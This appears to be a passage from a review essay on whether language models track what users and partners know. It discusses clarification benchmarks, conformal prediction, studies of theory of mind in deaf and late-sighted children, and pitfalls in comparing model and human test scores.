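Annese and colleagues tried to teach the matcher with examples from a planning program that computes the most efficient way to complete each task. Some examples showed the whole route to the goal, others showed how to reach a place where the agent would learn something new, and others compared the best next action with its alternatives. A language model wrote a reason for each step. The matcher saw examples from six scenarios and then attempted the seventh.

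The examples produced no consistent improvement. Without examples, the matcher asked an average of 0.91 questions per task, compared with the planner's 0.43. It also asked at the wrong times. It asked about two questions in Distractor, where the planner went to look instead, and none in Near, where the planner asked one. Annese and colleagues suggest that the model acts as if asking questions has almost no downside. That would explain the extra questions, but not why it failed to ask when both objects fitted the request.

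### Deciding when to ask

How often people ask for clarification depends on what they are doing. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites Madureira and Schlangen's estimates that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which one person follows another's instructions. An assistant that carries out tasks should therefore probably ask more often than one that chats.

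*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) studied real conversations, including chatbot logs from WildChat and Bing Chat. It looked for grounding, which is how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other, for example by asking for clarification. According to a summary in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li et al., 2026), models initiated grounding far less often than people did, and early failures to do so predicted trouble later in the conversation. The logs show ordinary use, not a test in which the instruction stays the same while the user's knowledge varies. When a model didn't ask a question, it may have misjudged the user's knowledge, guessed a preference or not noticed the ambiguity.

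*AmbiK* is a set of 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot, each with a list of what the kitchen contains. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" or just into "a mug", when the kitchen has a glass mug as well. Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous instructions by what the robot should do about them:

- 42% depend on the user's preferences, such as the choice of mug, and the robot should always ask.
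- 42.5% depend on common sense. The robot shouldn't ask whether to wash vegetables for a salad, for example.
- 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a plate that can go in the microwave. The robot should still limit its questions, but an obvious one does less harm here.

#### Turning probabilities into questions

Several robot systems decide whether to act or ask with a method called conformal prediction, which works like this:

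1. A language model lists possible next actions, with a probability for each.
2. The developer tests the model on solved examples and sets a cutoff that keeps the correct action on the list as often as required, say 90% of the time.
3. In a new task, the robot discards every action below the cutoff. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to deleting March and 0.25 to deleting January (these numbers are also invented). With a cutoff of 0.2, both actions remain, so the assistant asks the user which one to take. With a cutoff of 0.3, only deleting March remains, so the assistant does it. The 90% guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the solved examples. The basic method also ignores how much damage a mistake would do, so the developer has to demand a stricter guarantee where mistakes are more serious.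 Ivanova and colleagues mention a 2024 refinement by Lidard and colleagues that accounts for each action's risk.

Ivanova and colleagues tested three versions of conformal prediction and two simpler methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. All five methods performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that the probabilities these models produce are probably a poor measure of their uncertainty. An assistant also needs reliable probabilities to weigh the expected loss from a mistake against the burden of asking the user a question. The models tested are several generations old, so newer ones may estimate their uncertainty better.

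AmbiK reverses the folder test by keeping the surroundings the same and varying the wording. It also excludes earlier exchanges with the user. If a user asks for the ceramic cup and then says "Put the cup on the kitchen table", most listeners would know which cup to move. Ivanova and colleagues still count the second instruction as ambiguous whenever there are several cups, so that every method faces the same problem. Under the annotation guidelines, an instruction is unambiguous if a person with ordinary knowledge of the world could carry it out without asking. A robot could therefore get a perfect score on AmbiK by using common sense and asking about preferences, without keeping any record of what its user knows.

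A developer might add such a record by extending LAP, one of the tested methods. LAP multiplies each action's probability by a score for whether the action is possible, which depends partly on whether the objects involved are present. The January report is present, so it passes this check. A similar score for whether the user knows about each file would lower the probability of deleting the January report, and the assistant could then delete the March report without asking.

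### Building common ground over several rounds

To test whether models build common ground with a partner, Zeng and colleagues had pairs match pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. One partner, the director, described the baskets in order by text message. The other, the matcher, picked them out from a set with four extra baskets and could ask questions at any time. Each pair repeated the task four times with the baskets in different orders.

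People usually get faster at describing objects to a partner by agreeing on short names. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", so they no longer had to describe its shape. A short name works only because both partners remember how they arrived at it, so using one is a sign of common ground.

The study compared human pairs with pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played one or both roles. The table gives first-round accuracy and the average changes from one round to the next.

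| Director | Matcher | Pairs | First-round accuracy | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round | Change in messages per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | About 80% | +4.0 points | −74.9 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +10.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | 22 | About 85% | −15.3 points | −24.7 | +0.2 |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | 17 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points | −129.1 | −5.7 |

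Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more efficient. Pairs with a human director and a GPT-5.2 matcher also exchanged fewer messages over time, but they started with many more. They used fewer words too, but the decrease was too variable to be statistically significant. Two copies of GPT-5.2 began with higher accuracy than the human pairs, but their accuracy had fallen to 77% by the fourth round. They also used about three times as many words as the human pairs.

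GPT-5.2 often asked for confirmation, whether or not it needed to. As a matcher, it often repeated the director's whole description, and in some sessions it ended every message with a confirmation question. As a director, it kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, and it sometimes described the wrong basket. Human matchers mostly gave brief replies like "got it", and the few who asked questions soon stopped. The steep fall in accuracy with a GPT-5.2 director may therefore be partly due to people giving up on their partner.

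The main experiment ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to "none" so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up runs with two copies of GPT-5.2 and reasoning set to low, medium or high, fourth-round accuracy was 92%, 92% and 100%. Accuracy no longer declined steadily, although the researchers ran each setting only once or twice. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these runs because accuracy did not improve steadily. That is weak evidence, since accuracy started at 92% or higher and had little room to improve. The models' descriptions also stayed wordy, which is better evidence because the models could have shortened them without becoming less accurate.

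Zeng and colleagues also summarise attempts to train models for this kind of conversation. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained an open model on evidence of whether its communication had succeeded, and its performance improved but stayed below human level. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to form short names with a partner, and their messages became up to 26% shorter in a reference game. These experiments show that training can change how models refer to things, but they don't test whether a trained model asks the right question when a user's instruction is ambiguous.

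The basket study varies who takes part and how much history they share, but not what the director knows when giving a particular description. An experimenter could vary this by having either the partner who helped choose the name "the scary rodent" or a newcomer who never heard it say those words to the matcher. The matcher should rely on the earlier agreement if the partner is speaking, but if the newcomer is, it should consider whether another basket fits the words better, or ask.

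### When every speaker has a private view

In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three directors each see a different side of a target structure made of coloured blocks, and none of them can work out the whole structure alone. A builder sees only the directors' messages and what it has built so far. On each turn, the builder places a block, removes one or asks for clarification.

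The researchers tested 15 models as directors on 20 structures, with 20 turns per structure. GPT-4o mini was always the builder. To limit the effect of its poor spatial reasoning, the researchers gave it up to five correct moves per turn in the prompt, when any were available, and it had to work out which of them the directors were describing. The experiment therefore mainly tests how well models give instructions, while the studies of Tomcat and the Milan-Bicocca matcher test how well models interpret them.

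Directors running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress, reaching 0.675 on a scale where 1 means a finished structure. Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model from 2023, reached 0.631, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.285. GPT-4o mini graded the directors' messages for how well they accounted for what the builder and the other directors knew. GPT-4.1 mini received the highest grade, 0.787, but its progress score was only 0.312. GPT-4o received a grade of 0.706 and a progress score of 0.588.

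Nath and colleagues attribute this mismatch to "correction spirals". A director that makes good use of its own view notices apparent mistakes that the others can't see, and tells the builder to remove blocks. With GPT-4.1 mini as the directors, the builder tried to remove a block on 46% of turns, although about 95% of the correct moves across all the games were placements. Each unnecessary removal used up a turn. Across the 15 models, excess removals accounted for most of the link between using a private view well and making little progress.

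That explanation is plausible, but 15 models is a small sample for such an analysis, and the results may be specific to this builder. A more capable builder might have understood the detailed corrections or rejected the mistaken ones. The grades also come from GPT-4o mini, which may give high grades to messages that sound considerate even if a builder can't act on them. Because each structure is new, CRAFT doesn't test whether partners gradually need fewer words, as people did with the baskets.

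The blocks used by Nath and colleagues would suit a test they did not run, in which the builder receives the same message from directors with different views. A long block looks small to a director who can see only one end of it. "Put a small orange block in the corner" could therefore mean a long block when it comes from that director, but would have to mean a short one when it comes from a director who can see the long block's full length. An experimenter could tell the builder what each director can see and change only who sends the message. A builder that used the director's knowledge would consider both blocks when the director could see only one end of the long one, and might ask another director before choosing.

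## How different developmental histories limit the comparison

Several of these studies compare models with people. Saad and colleagues compared their agent with 52 students, and Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with human pairs. Two people with the same score on a perspective-taking test probably have similar abilities, because they learned the skill in similar ways. A model learned it very differently, so the same score may reflect different abilities, and the same error may have a different cause.

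### How children learn to take perspectives

Children follow other people's attention long before they can say what anyone believes. Bambini and Lecce report that very early communication depends heavily on interaction with carers and on joint attention, in which a child and another person attend to something together. The link between communication and theory of mind changes as children grow. From about three to nine, their understanding of irony and deceit seems fairly independent of theory of mind, while their understanding of metaphor is still linked to it, though less so towards the age of ten. Even among people, the same score can reflect different abilities at different ages.

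Children also hear people talk about minds. *Differential Effects of the Home Language and Literacy Environment on Child Language* describes evidence that talk between parents and children promotes theory of mind, perhaps especially talk about wants, beliefs and knowledge. Grammar may also help. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, give the example "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". That sentence can be true even if Fred stayed at home, so a child who understands it has a way to separate what Mary thinks from what happened.

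To pass a false-belief test, a child must also hold back the answer that fits what the child knows. Children usually pass at four or five, but *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* notes that three-year-olds can pass when the test demands less memory and attention. Tests that record where infants look suggest children under two can already attribute false beliefs, but according to *False belief understanding in deaf children*, researchers still dispute that interpretation. The age at which children seem to acquire the ability therefore depends on what else the test requires.

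### Late access to language

Attention, conversation and self-control normally develop together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Deaf children with hearing parents often have plenty of company but little language they can fully perceive. Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged from 3 years 11 months to 8 years 3 months. The children used either American Sign Language or spoken English, and had either deaf or hearing parents. They took tests of language and of reasoning about false beliefs and what other people know. The children of hearing parents, who typically learn language late, were significantly delayed on the theory of mind tests. Studies of deaf children who can sign with deaf parents from the start have found no such delay.

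A child could fail a false-belief test because they don't understand the words. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies that tried to rule this out by using as little language as possible. Children's vocabulary and their understanding of sentences like the one about Mary and Fred still predicted success. So language seems to help children develop false-belief reasoning as well as understand the test.

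In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed adolescent and adult users of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. Deaf children at boarding schools had invented the language only a few decades earlier. Some adults had learned an early, rudimentary form as children, while other signers were fluent in a later form. According to Scientific American, the later form had signs for "know" and "think". The adults who had learned the early form used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief test that required little language. Signers whose language developed during the two years also improved at understanding false beliefs.

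Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language drives this development over and above social experience. The change within individuals supports this conclusion, since the adults already had many years of social experience. But people learn new signs from other signers, so those who gained language may also have begun socializing with new kinds of people.

Language seems to matter less for working out what someone can see than for understanding false beliefs. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, studied homesigners, deaf adults who communicate with their own gestures because they never learned a conventional language. These adults had more than 25 years of life experience but little or no exposure to language. They succeeded at visual perspective-taking but showed limited understanding of false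 beliefs. The director task mostly requires visual perspective-taking, while the story about Maxi's chocolate requires understanding false beliefs. A model trained on text has almost the opposite history, with a vast amount of language and no experience of seeing. The order in which humans acquire these abilities is therefore a poor guide to which test a model should do better on.

Learning language late delays the ability to reason about other people's beliefs more than it prevents it. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues gave a false-belief test to deaf children aged 4 to 16, and significantly more of the 13- to 16-year-olds passed than younger children. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the effect may be weaker today because doctors diagnose deafness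 earlier and hearing devices have improved. One study of deaf young adults found no relation between the age at which they learned to sign and their scores on harder tests, such as understanding a double bluff. However, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* warns that the researchers probably gave those tests in writing, which may have lowered the scores of participants with weaker written language.

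### Late sight

If, from birth, people automatically work out what others can see, then someone who gained sight only in later childhood should do so too. Rubio-Fernandez, Long and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* with five girls in India, aged 9 to 18, who had been born with dense cataracts. Surgeons had removed the cataracts one to two years earlier for four of the girls and seven years earlier for the fifth.

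In the usual dot task, participants read a statement such as "He sees three", keep it in mind, and then check it against a picture. The required perspective often changes from one trial to the next. The simplified version removed both demands:

1. In the first 40 trials, the girls said whether they themselves saw one dot or two. A man stood in the picture, but the instructions didn't mention his view.
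2. In the next 40, they said whether the man saw one or two. Sometimes a dot was behind him, so he saw fewer than they did.

The girls repeated the task four times over two weeks and answered about 95% to 97% of trials correctly. None showed interference from the man's view in the first half. In the second half, the nine-year-old was slower when her view differed from his.

Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues gave the same task to 90 schoolchildren aged 5 to 10 and 30 adults. In the first half, the man's view again did not interfere with either group's responses. In the second half, the children were slower and made more errors when the man saw fewer dots than they did, and the slowdown was smaller in older children. The adults showed no significant effect, though their accuracy was 12% lower on those trials.

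Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues say the nine-year-old's slowness, which resembled that of much younger sighted children, supports the view that perspective-taking develops through experience. One girl is very weak evidence for this, especially since the other four showed no such effect. And because the sighted adults had no interference from the man's view, its absence in the girls can't be a result of late sight. The experiment is more informative about the test, because interference that psychologists had attributed to automatic mind-reading disappeared when participants no longer had to switch perspectives and remember a statement.

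### What a model learns from

The people who wrote a model's training text could already take other people's perspectives, and their stories, arguments and conversations are full of characters who act on what they know. A model can therefore learn from many examples how to correctly continue a story about a mistaken character. Children hear such stories too, but they also watch people search in the wrong place and are sometimes misunderstood themselves. Trott and colleagues note that a model's initial training includes no social interaction, physical environment or intention to communicate.

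Later training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, changes how the model interprets requests. Hu and colleagues describe a suggestion that training a model to cooperate can make it pay too much attention to irrelevant details, as if the speaker had mentioned them for a reason. Children also learn to please adults, but they aren't trained on a large set of rated answers shortly before a psychologist tests them.

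#### How far exposure to language goes

Trott and colleagues used this unusual history to ask how much of people's false-belief reasoning a learner could pick up from language alone. They wrote 12 new stories with 16 versions each. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Sean goes to get the book from the". For OpenAI's GPT-3, they compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

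log-odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

As expected, the value was higher when Sean was away, and GPT-3 gave the right ending the higher probability 74.5% of the time. Human participants, who each completed one story, were right 82.7% of the time. Whether Sean had seen the move also predicted people's answers better than GPT-3's probabilities alone did. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability, but people also rely on something else, since GPT-3 did worse despite being trained on more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

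Humans' lead over GPT-3 depends on which participants are counted. The study recruited 1,156 people and kept 613, mostly excluding those who couldn't say where the object had been at the start and the end. If it had kept everyone who named one of the two locations, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions are defensible, because most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention. The version of GPT-3 tested also had some training in following instructions, so even its successes don't come purely from exposure to text.

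In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 open models from five families. After a correction for the number of statistical tests, 14 of the models (34%) were sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models again reached 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect once the analysis accounted for model size.

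If that trend held, a model about ten times the size of the best one, which had 13 billion parameters, would reach the human average. This extrapolation is rough because the best model was not the largest and size left much of the variation unexplained. But it shows why a shortfall in these models can't establish that text is insufficient.

The finding about instruction tuning also contrasts with an earlier result that Hu and colleagues describe. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) found that models tuned on instructions could outperform children aged 7 to 10 on several theory of mind tests, while untuned models could not. But they tested tuned and untuned versions of the same model in only one family, so differences in size or design could explain much of the gap between tuned and untuned models. A more direct experiment, which Hu and colleagues recommend, would train otherwise identical models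 on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe".

### Equal scores from different computations

Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's behaviour from matching the computation behind it. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by some process f, while a model infers M′ by a process f′. A test usually checks only whether M′ = M, which doesn't establish that f′ = f.

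One example is a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Each time it fails, someone adds the missing answer, so its score rises without it learning to multiply. Similarly, deleting March in the folder example doesn't show that an assistant reasons about the user's knowledge, because an assistant that only ignores unopened files would also delete it.

Researchers can address this with cases where different processes should give different answers. Hu and colleagues recommend the AGENT benchmark, with which researchers can train a model on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then test it on scenes where the character does so by going through a hole in a barrier. A model that has learned only about bridges should fail. Researchers can also examine the process directly with patching, which Prakash and colleagues used to trace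 how a model looks up a belief.

Psychologists don't agree on how people understand one another. People might reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or respond to visible cues. An experiment showing that a model doesn't fit one of these accounts therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model differs from people. An assistant's process may also be good enough if it works in new situations, whether or not a person would use it.

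### Equal errors from different causes

A child who reaches for an object that the director can't see may know which object the director means but fail to stop themselves. Epley, Morewedge and Keysar support this explanation with their finding that children look at the hidden object as quickly as adults do but take longer to move on from it. A model that chooses the hidden block may instead have thought the request was about its own view, because rewording the request made such choices less common in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

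A child and a model that make the same number of errors might still need different help. The child might do better with a less tempting hidden object, and the model with a clearer request. An experimenter could test this by making each change separately for both groups. A clearer request might also help children, as Wang's worked example helped adults.

### Tests that appear in the training text

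Psychologists have published false-belief stories and their correct answers for decades, so a model was probably trained on many of them, whereas a four-year-old usually hears the story for the first time during the test. Hu and colleagues are especially concerned about "training away", in which a company trains its model on the questions it failed and releases a version that scores higher but handles new questions the same way as before.

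New questions help only until a developer trains a model on them. Trott and colleagues wrote theirs in 2022 and put their materials online, so some of the 41 models in the 2026 study could have been trained on them. Hu and colleagues recommend open models, whose weights stay fixed after release. If the training text is also public, researchers can search it for the test questions. With closed models, they can generate new scenes, keep some of them private, and record when they tested each version.

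### Demands unrelated to perspective-taking

In one well-known story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. Several models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent instead, they gave the same answer, which was now wrong. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could fail here because it doesn't connect transparency with being able to see inside. People also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

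Hu and colleagues, drawing on Hu and Frank (2024), call such requirements auxiliary demands. They recommend that researchers list these demands, add control questions for each, and measure human accuracy instead of assuming people would answer everything correctly. A control for the popcorn story could ask whether someone holding a transparent bag can see what is in it.

Turning a test into text can create a demand that the original lacked. A child watching an experimenter act out a scene with dolls can ignore most of what is in view, but in a written version someone has chosen to mention every detail, so each one seems relevant. In one story from a published test, a hard drive of audio files has a label that "confusingly" says it holds video. A computer engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, but the word "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect that she will still be confused.

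The purpose of a test determines which difficulties a researcher should remove. Someone studying whether a model can represent another person's knowledge should remove any that are unrelated to that ability. A developer deciding whether to let an assistant delete files should keep those that users will create, because an assistant that loses track of a long access log can delete the wrong report even if it represents the user's knowledge correctly.

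### Measures that may not fit a model

Psychologists validate their tests on people, and a measure that works for people may mean little for a model. Millière and Rathkopf warned in 2024 about such anthropocentric bias in evaluating language models. The dot task, for instance, relies on people slowing down when two perspectives conflict, but a model's response time depends partly on the servers it runs on. A researcher could count the words in the model's chain of thought instead, but would first need to show that this count rises when a task is hard for reasons unrelated to perspective.

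Zhang and colleagues gave their nine models a second task that illustrates the problem. Psychologists show people silent films, each about 20 seconds long, of two moving triangles and ask what is happening. In some films, one triangle seems to coax or mock the other. The answers are scored from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attribute to the triangles. In an earlier study, non-autistic adults averaged 4.3 and autistic adults 2.9. The models averaged 2.31. When intention and appropriateness scores were combined, all nine models scored closer to the autistic adults than to the non-autistic adults.

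However, the people watched a film, while each model saw 16 still frames in a grid. Reversing the order of the frames hardly affected the intention scores of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested this way (2.56 compared with 2.65), so those models probably made little use of the direction of movement. Human raters scored the people's descriptions, while language models scored the models' descriptions. A model's low score could therefore reflect trouble reading the grid or differences in scoring. The comparison would be much fairer if people saw the same grids and the same judges scored both sets of descriptions.

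### A gap of 0.59 and the ages beside it

Zhang and colleagues also compare their models with age groups on the director task. They use a single number:

gap = P(correct about what the director sees) − P(correct action)

The models' average gap was 0.59. Zhang and colleagues compare this with gaps of about 0.44 for adults, 0.34 for autistic adults, and between 0.59 (ages 14.0 to 17.7) and 0.72 (ages 7.3 to 9.7) for younger groups. They write that the models make the egocentric error "like children rather than adults", but they call the comparison descriptive and decline to assign any model a developmental age.

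The first difficulty is the source of the human values. If a study had not published a gap, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed one from its published accuracies on the closest available version of the task. They name the source for each group in their appendix but don't give the two accuracies behind each gap. The values for the younger groups come from Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore, who compared following a director with following a rule about grey slots. Neither condition includes a question about what the director can see, so it is unclear what Zhang and colleagues used in place of the visibility question.

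The difference between two scores also doesn't show how high either score was. The table shows this for some of the models and for the adults in Wang's first experiment, assuming all those adults knew what the director could see.

| Listener | Correct about what the director sees | Correct action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 71% | 12% | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0 |
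| Adults without the worked example | 100% (assumed) | 44% | 0.56 |
| Adults with the worked example | 100% (assumed) | 95% | 0.05 |

Kimi K2.6 has the most adult-like gap of the nine models, although it never chose the right block. Its gap is small only because it often misjudged what the director could see. When Zhang and colleagues compared each model with all the human groups, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were the two that came out closest to non-autistic adults. These two models also had the lowest visibility scores. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no errors but came out closest to autistic adults, because 0 is nearer to 0.34 than to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is an artefact.

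Two groups with the same gap can also act very differently. If teenagers always knew what the director saw but had the same gap of 0.59 as the models, they would choose the right object 41% of the time, compared with the models' 12%.

There is also no single adult gap to use as a standard. In Wang's experiment, a short explanation made the difference between adults having a gap close to the teenagers' and having almost none. Rewording the request changed the gap for one of Guo's models by at least as much. Rewriting the instructions for either the adults or the model could therefore change the model's apparent age.

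The comparison supports the modest conclusion that, with this prompt, most of the models answered questions about the director's view much better than they acted on it, a gap in the same direction as the one researchers have found in people. It doesn't show that the models reason like 14-year-olds or will grow out of this gap. We use a teenager's score to form expectations about what else that person can do and how they will change over the next few years, but nobody has shown that a model's score supports either expectation.

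### What shared tasks can still show

A different history is a problem when asking whether a model has a human ability, but it is useful when asking what a learner can get from text. In the 2022 study, GPT-3 leaned towards the original location when a story ended with what Sean "thinks", and towards the new one when it ended with where he goes to get the book, so "thinks" made a false belief seem more likely. In the 2026 study, Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people. Its size in people fell within the range of the 41 models, so a learner could in principle pick it up from patterns in language. However, whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers considerably more than any model's. Because people and models had the same stories, the researchers could tell these two results apart, which they could not have done by comparing overall accuracy.

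The folder test could work the same way if people and models received the same listing, instruction and access record. An experimenter could then compare how much each group's choices depend on what the user knows:

sensitivity = P(chooses March | user has never come across January) − P(chooses March | user has read all three)

Suppose people choose March 80% of the time in the first version and 10% in the second, while a model chooses it 95% and 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). The model does better than people on the first version, but its sensitivity is 0.05, compared with 0.70 for people. An age group or an average from another experiment couldn't show this difference, because neither measures how people or the model respond when the user's knowledge changes.

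Running Guo's comparison on people and the model, with and without a question about what the user knows, would show whether the question affects them differently. If the question made people more sensitive and the model less sensitive, developers could stop assuming that a reminder that helps a human assistant will also help the model, even before anyone had explained the difference.
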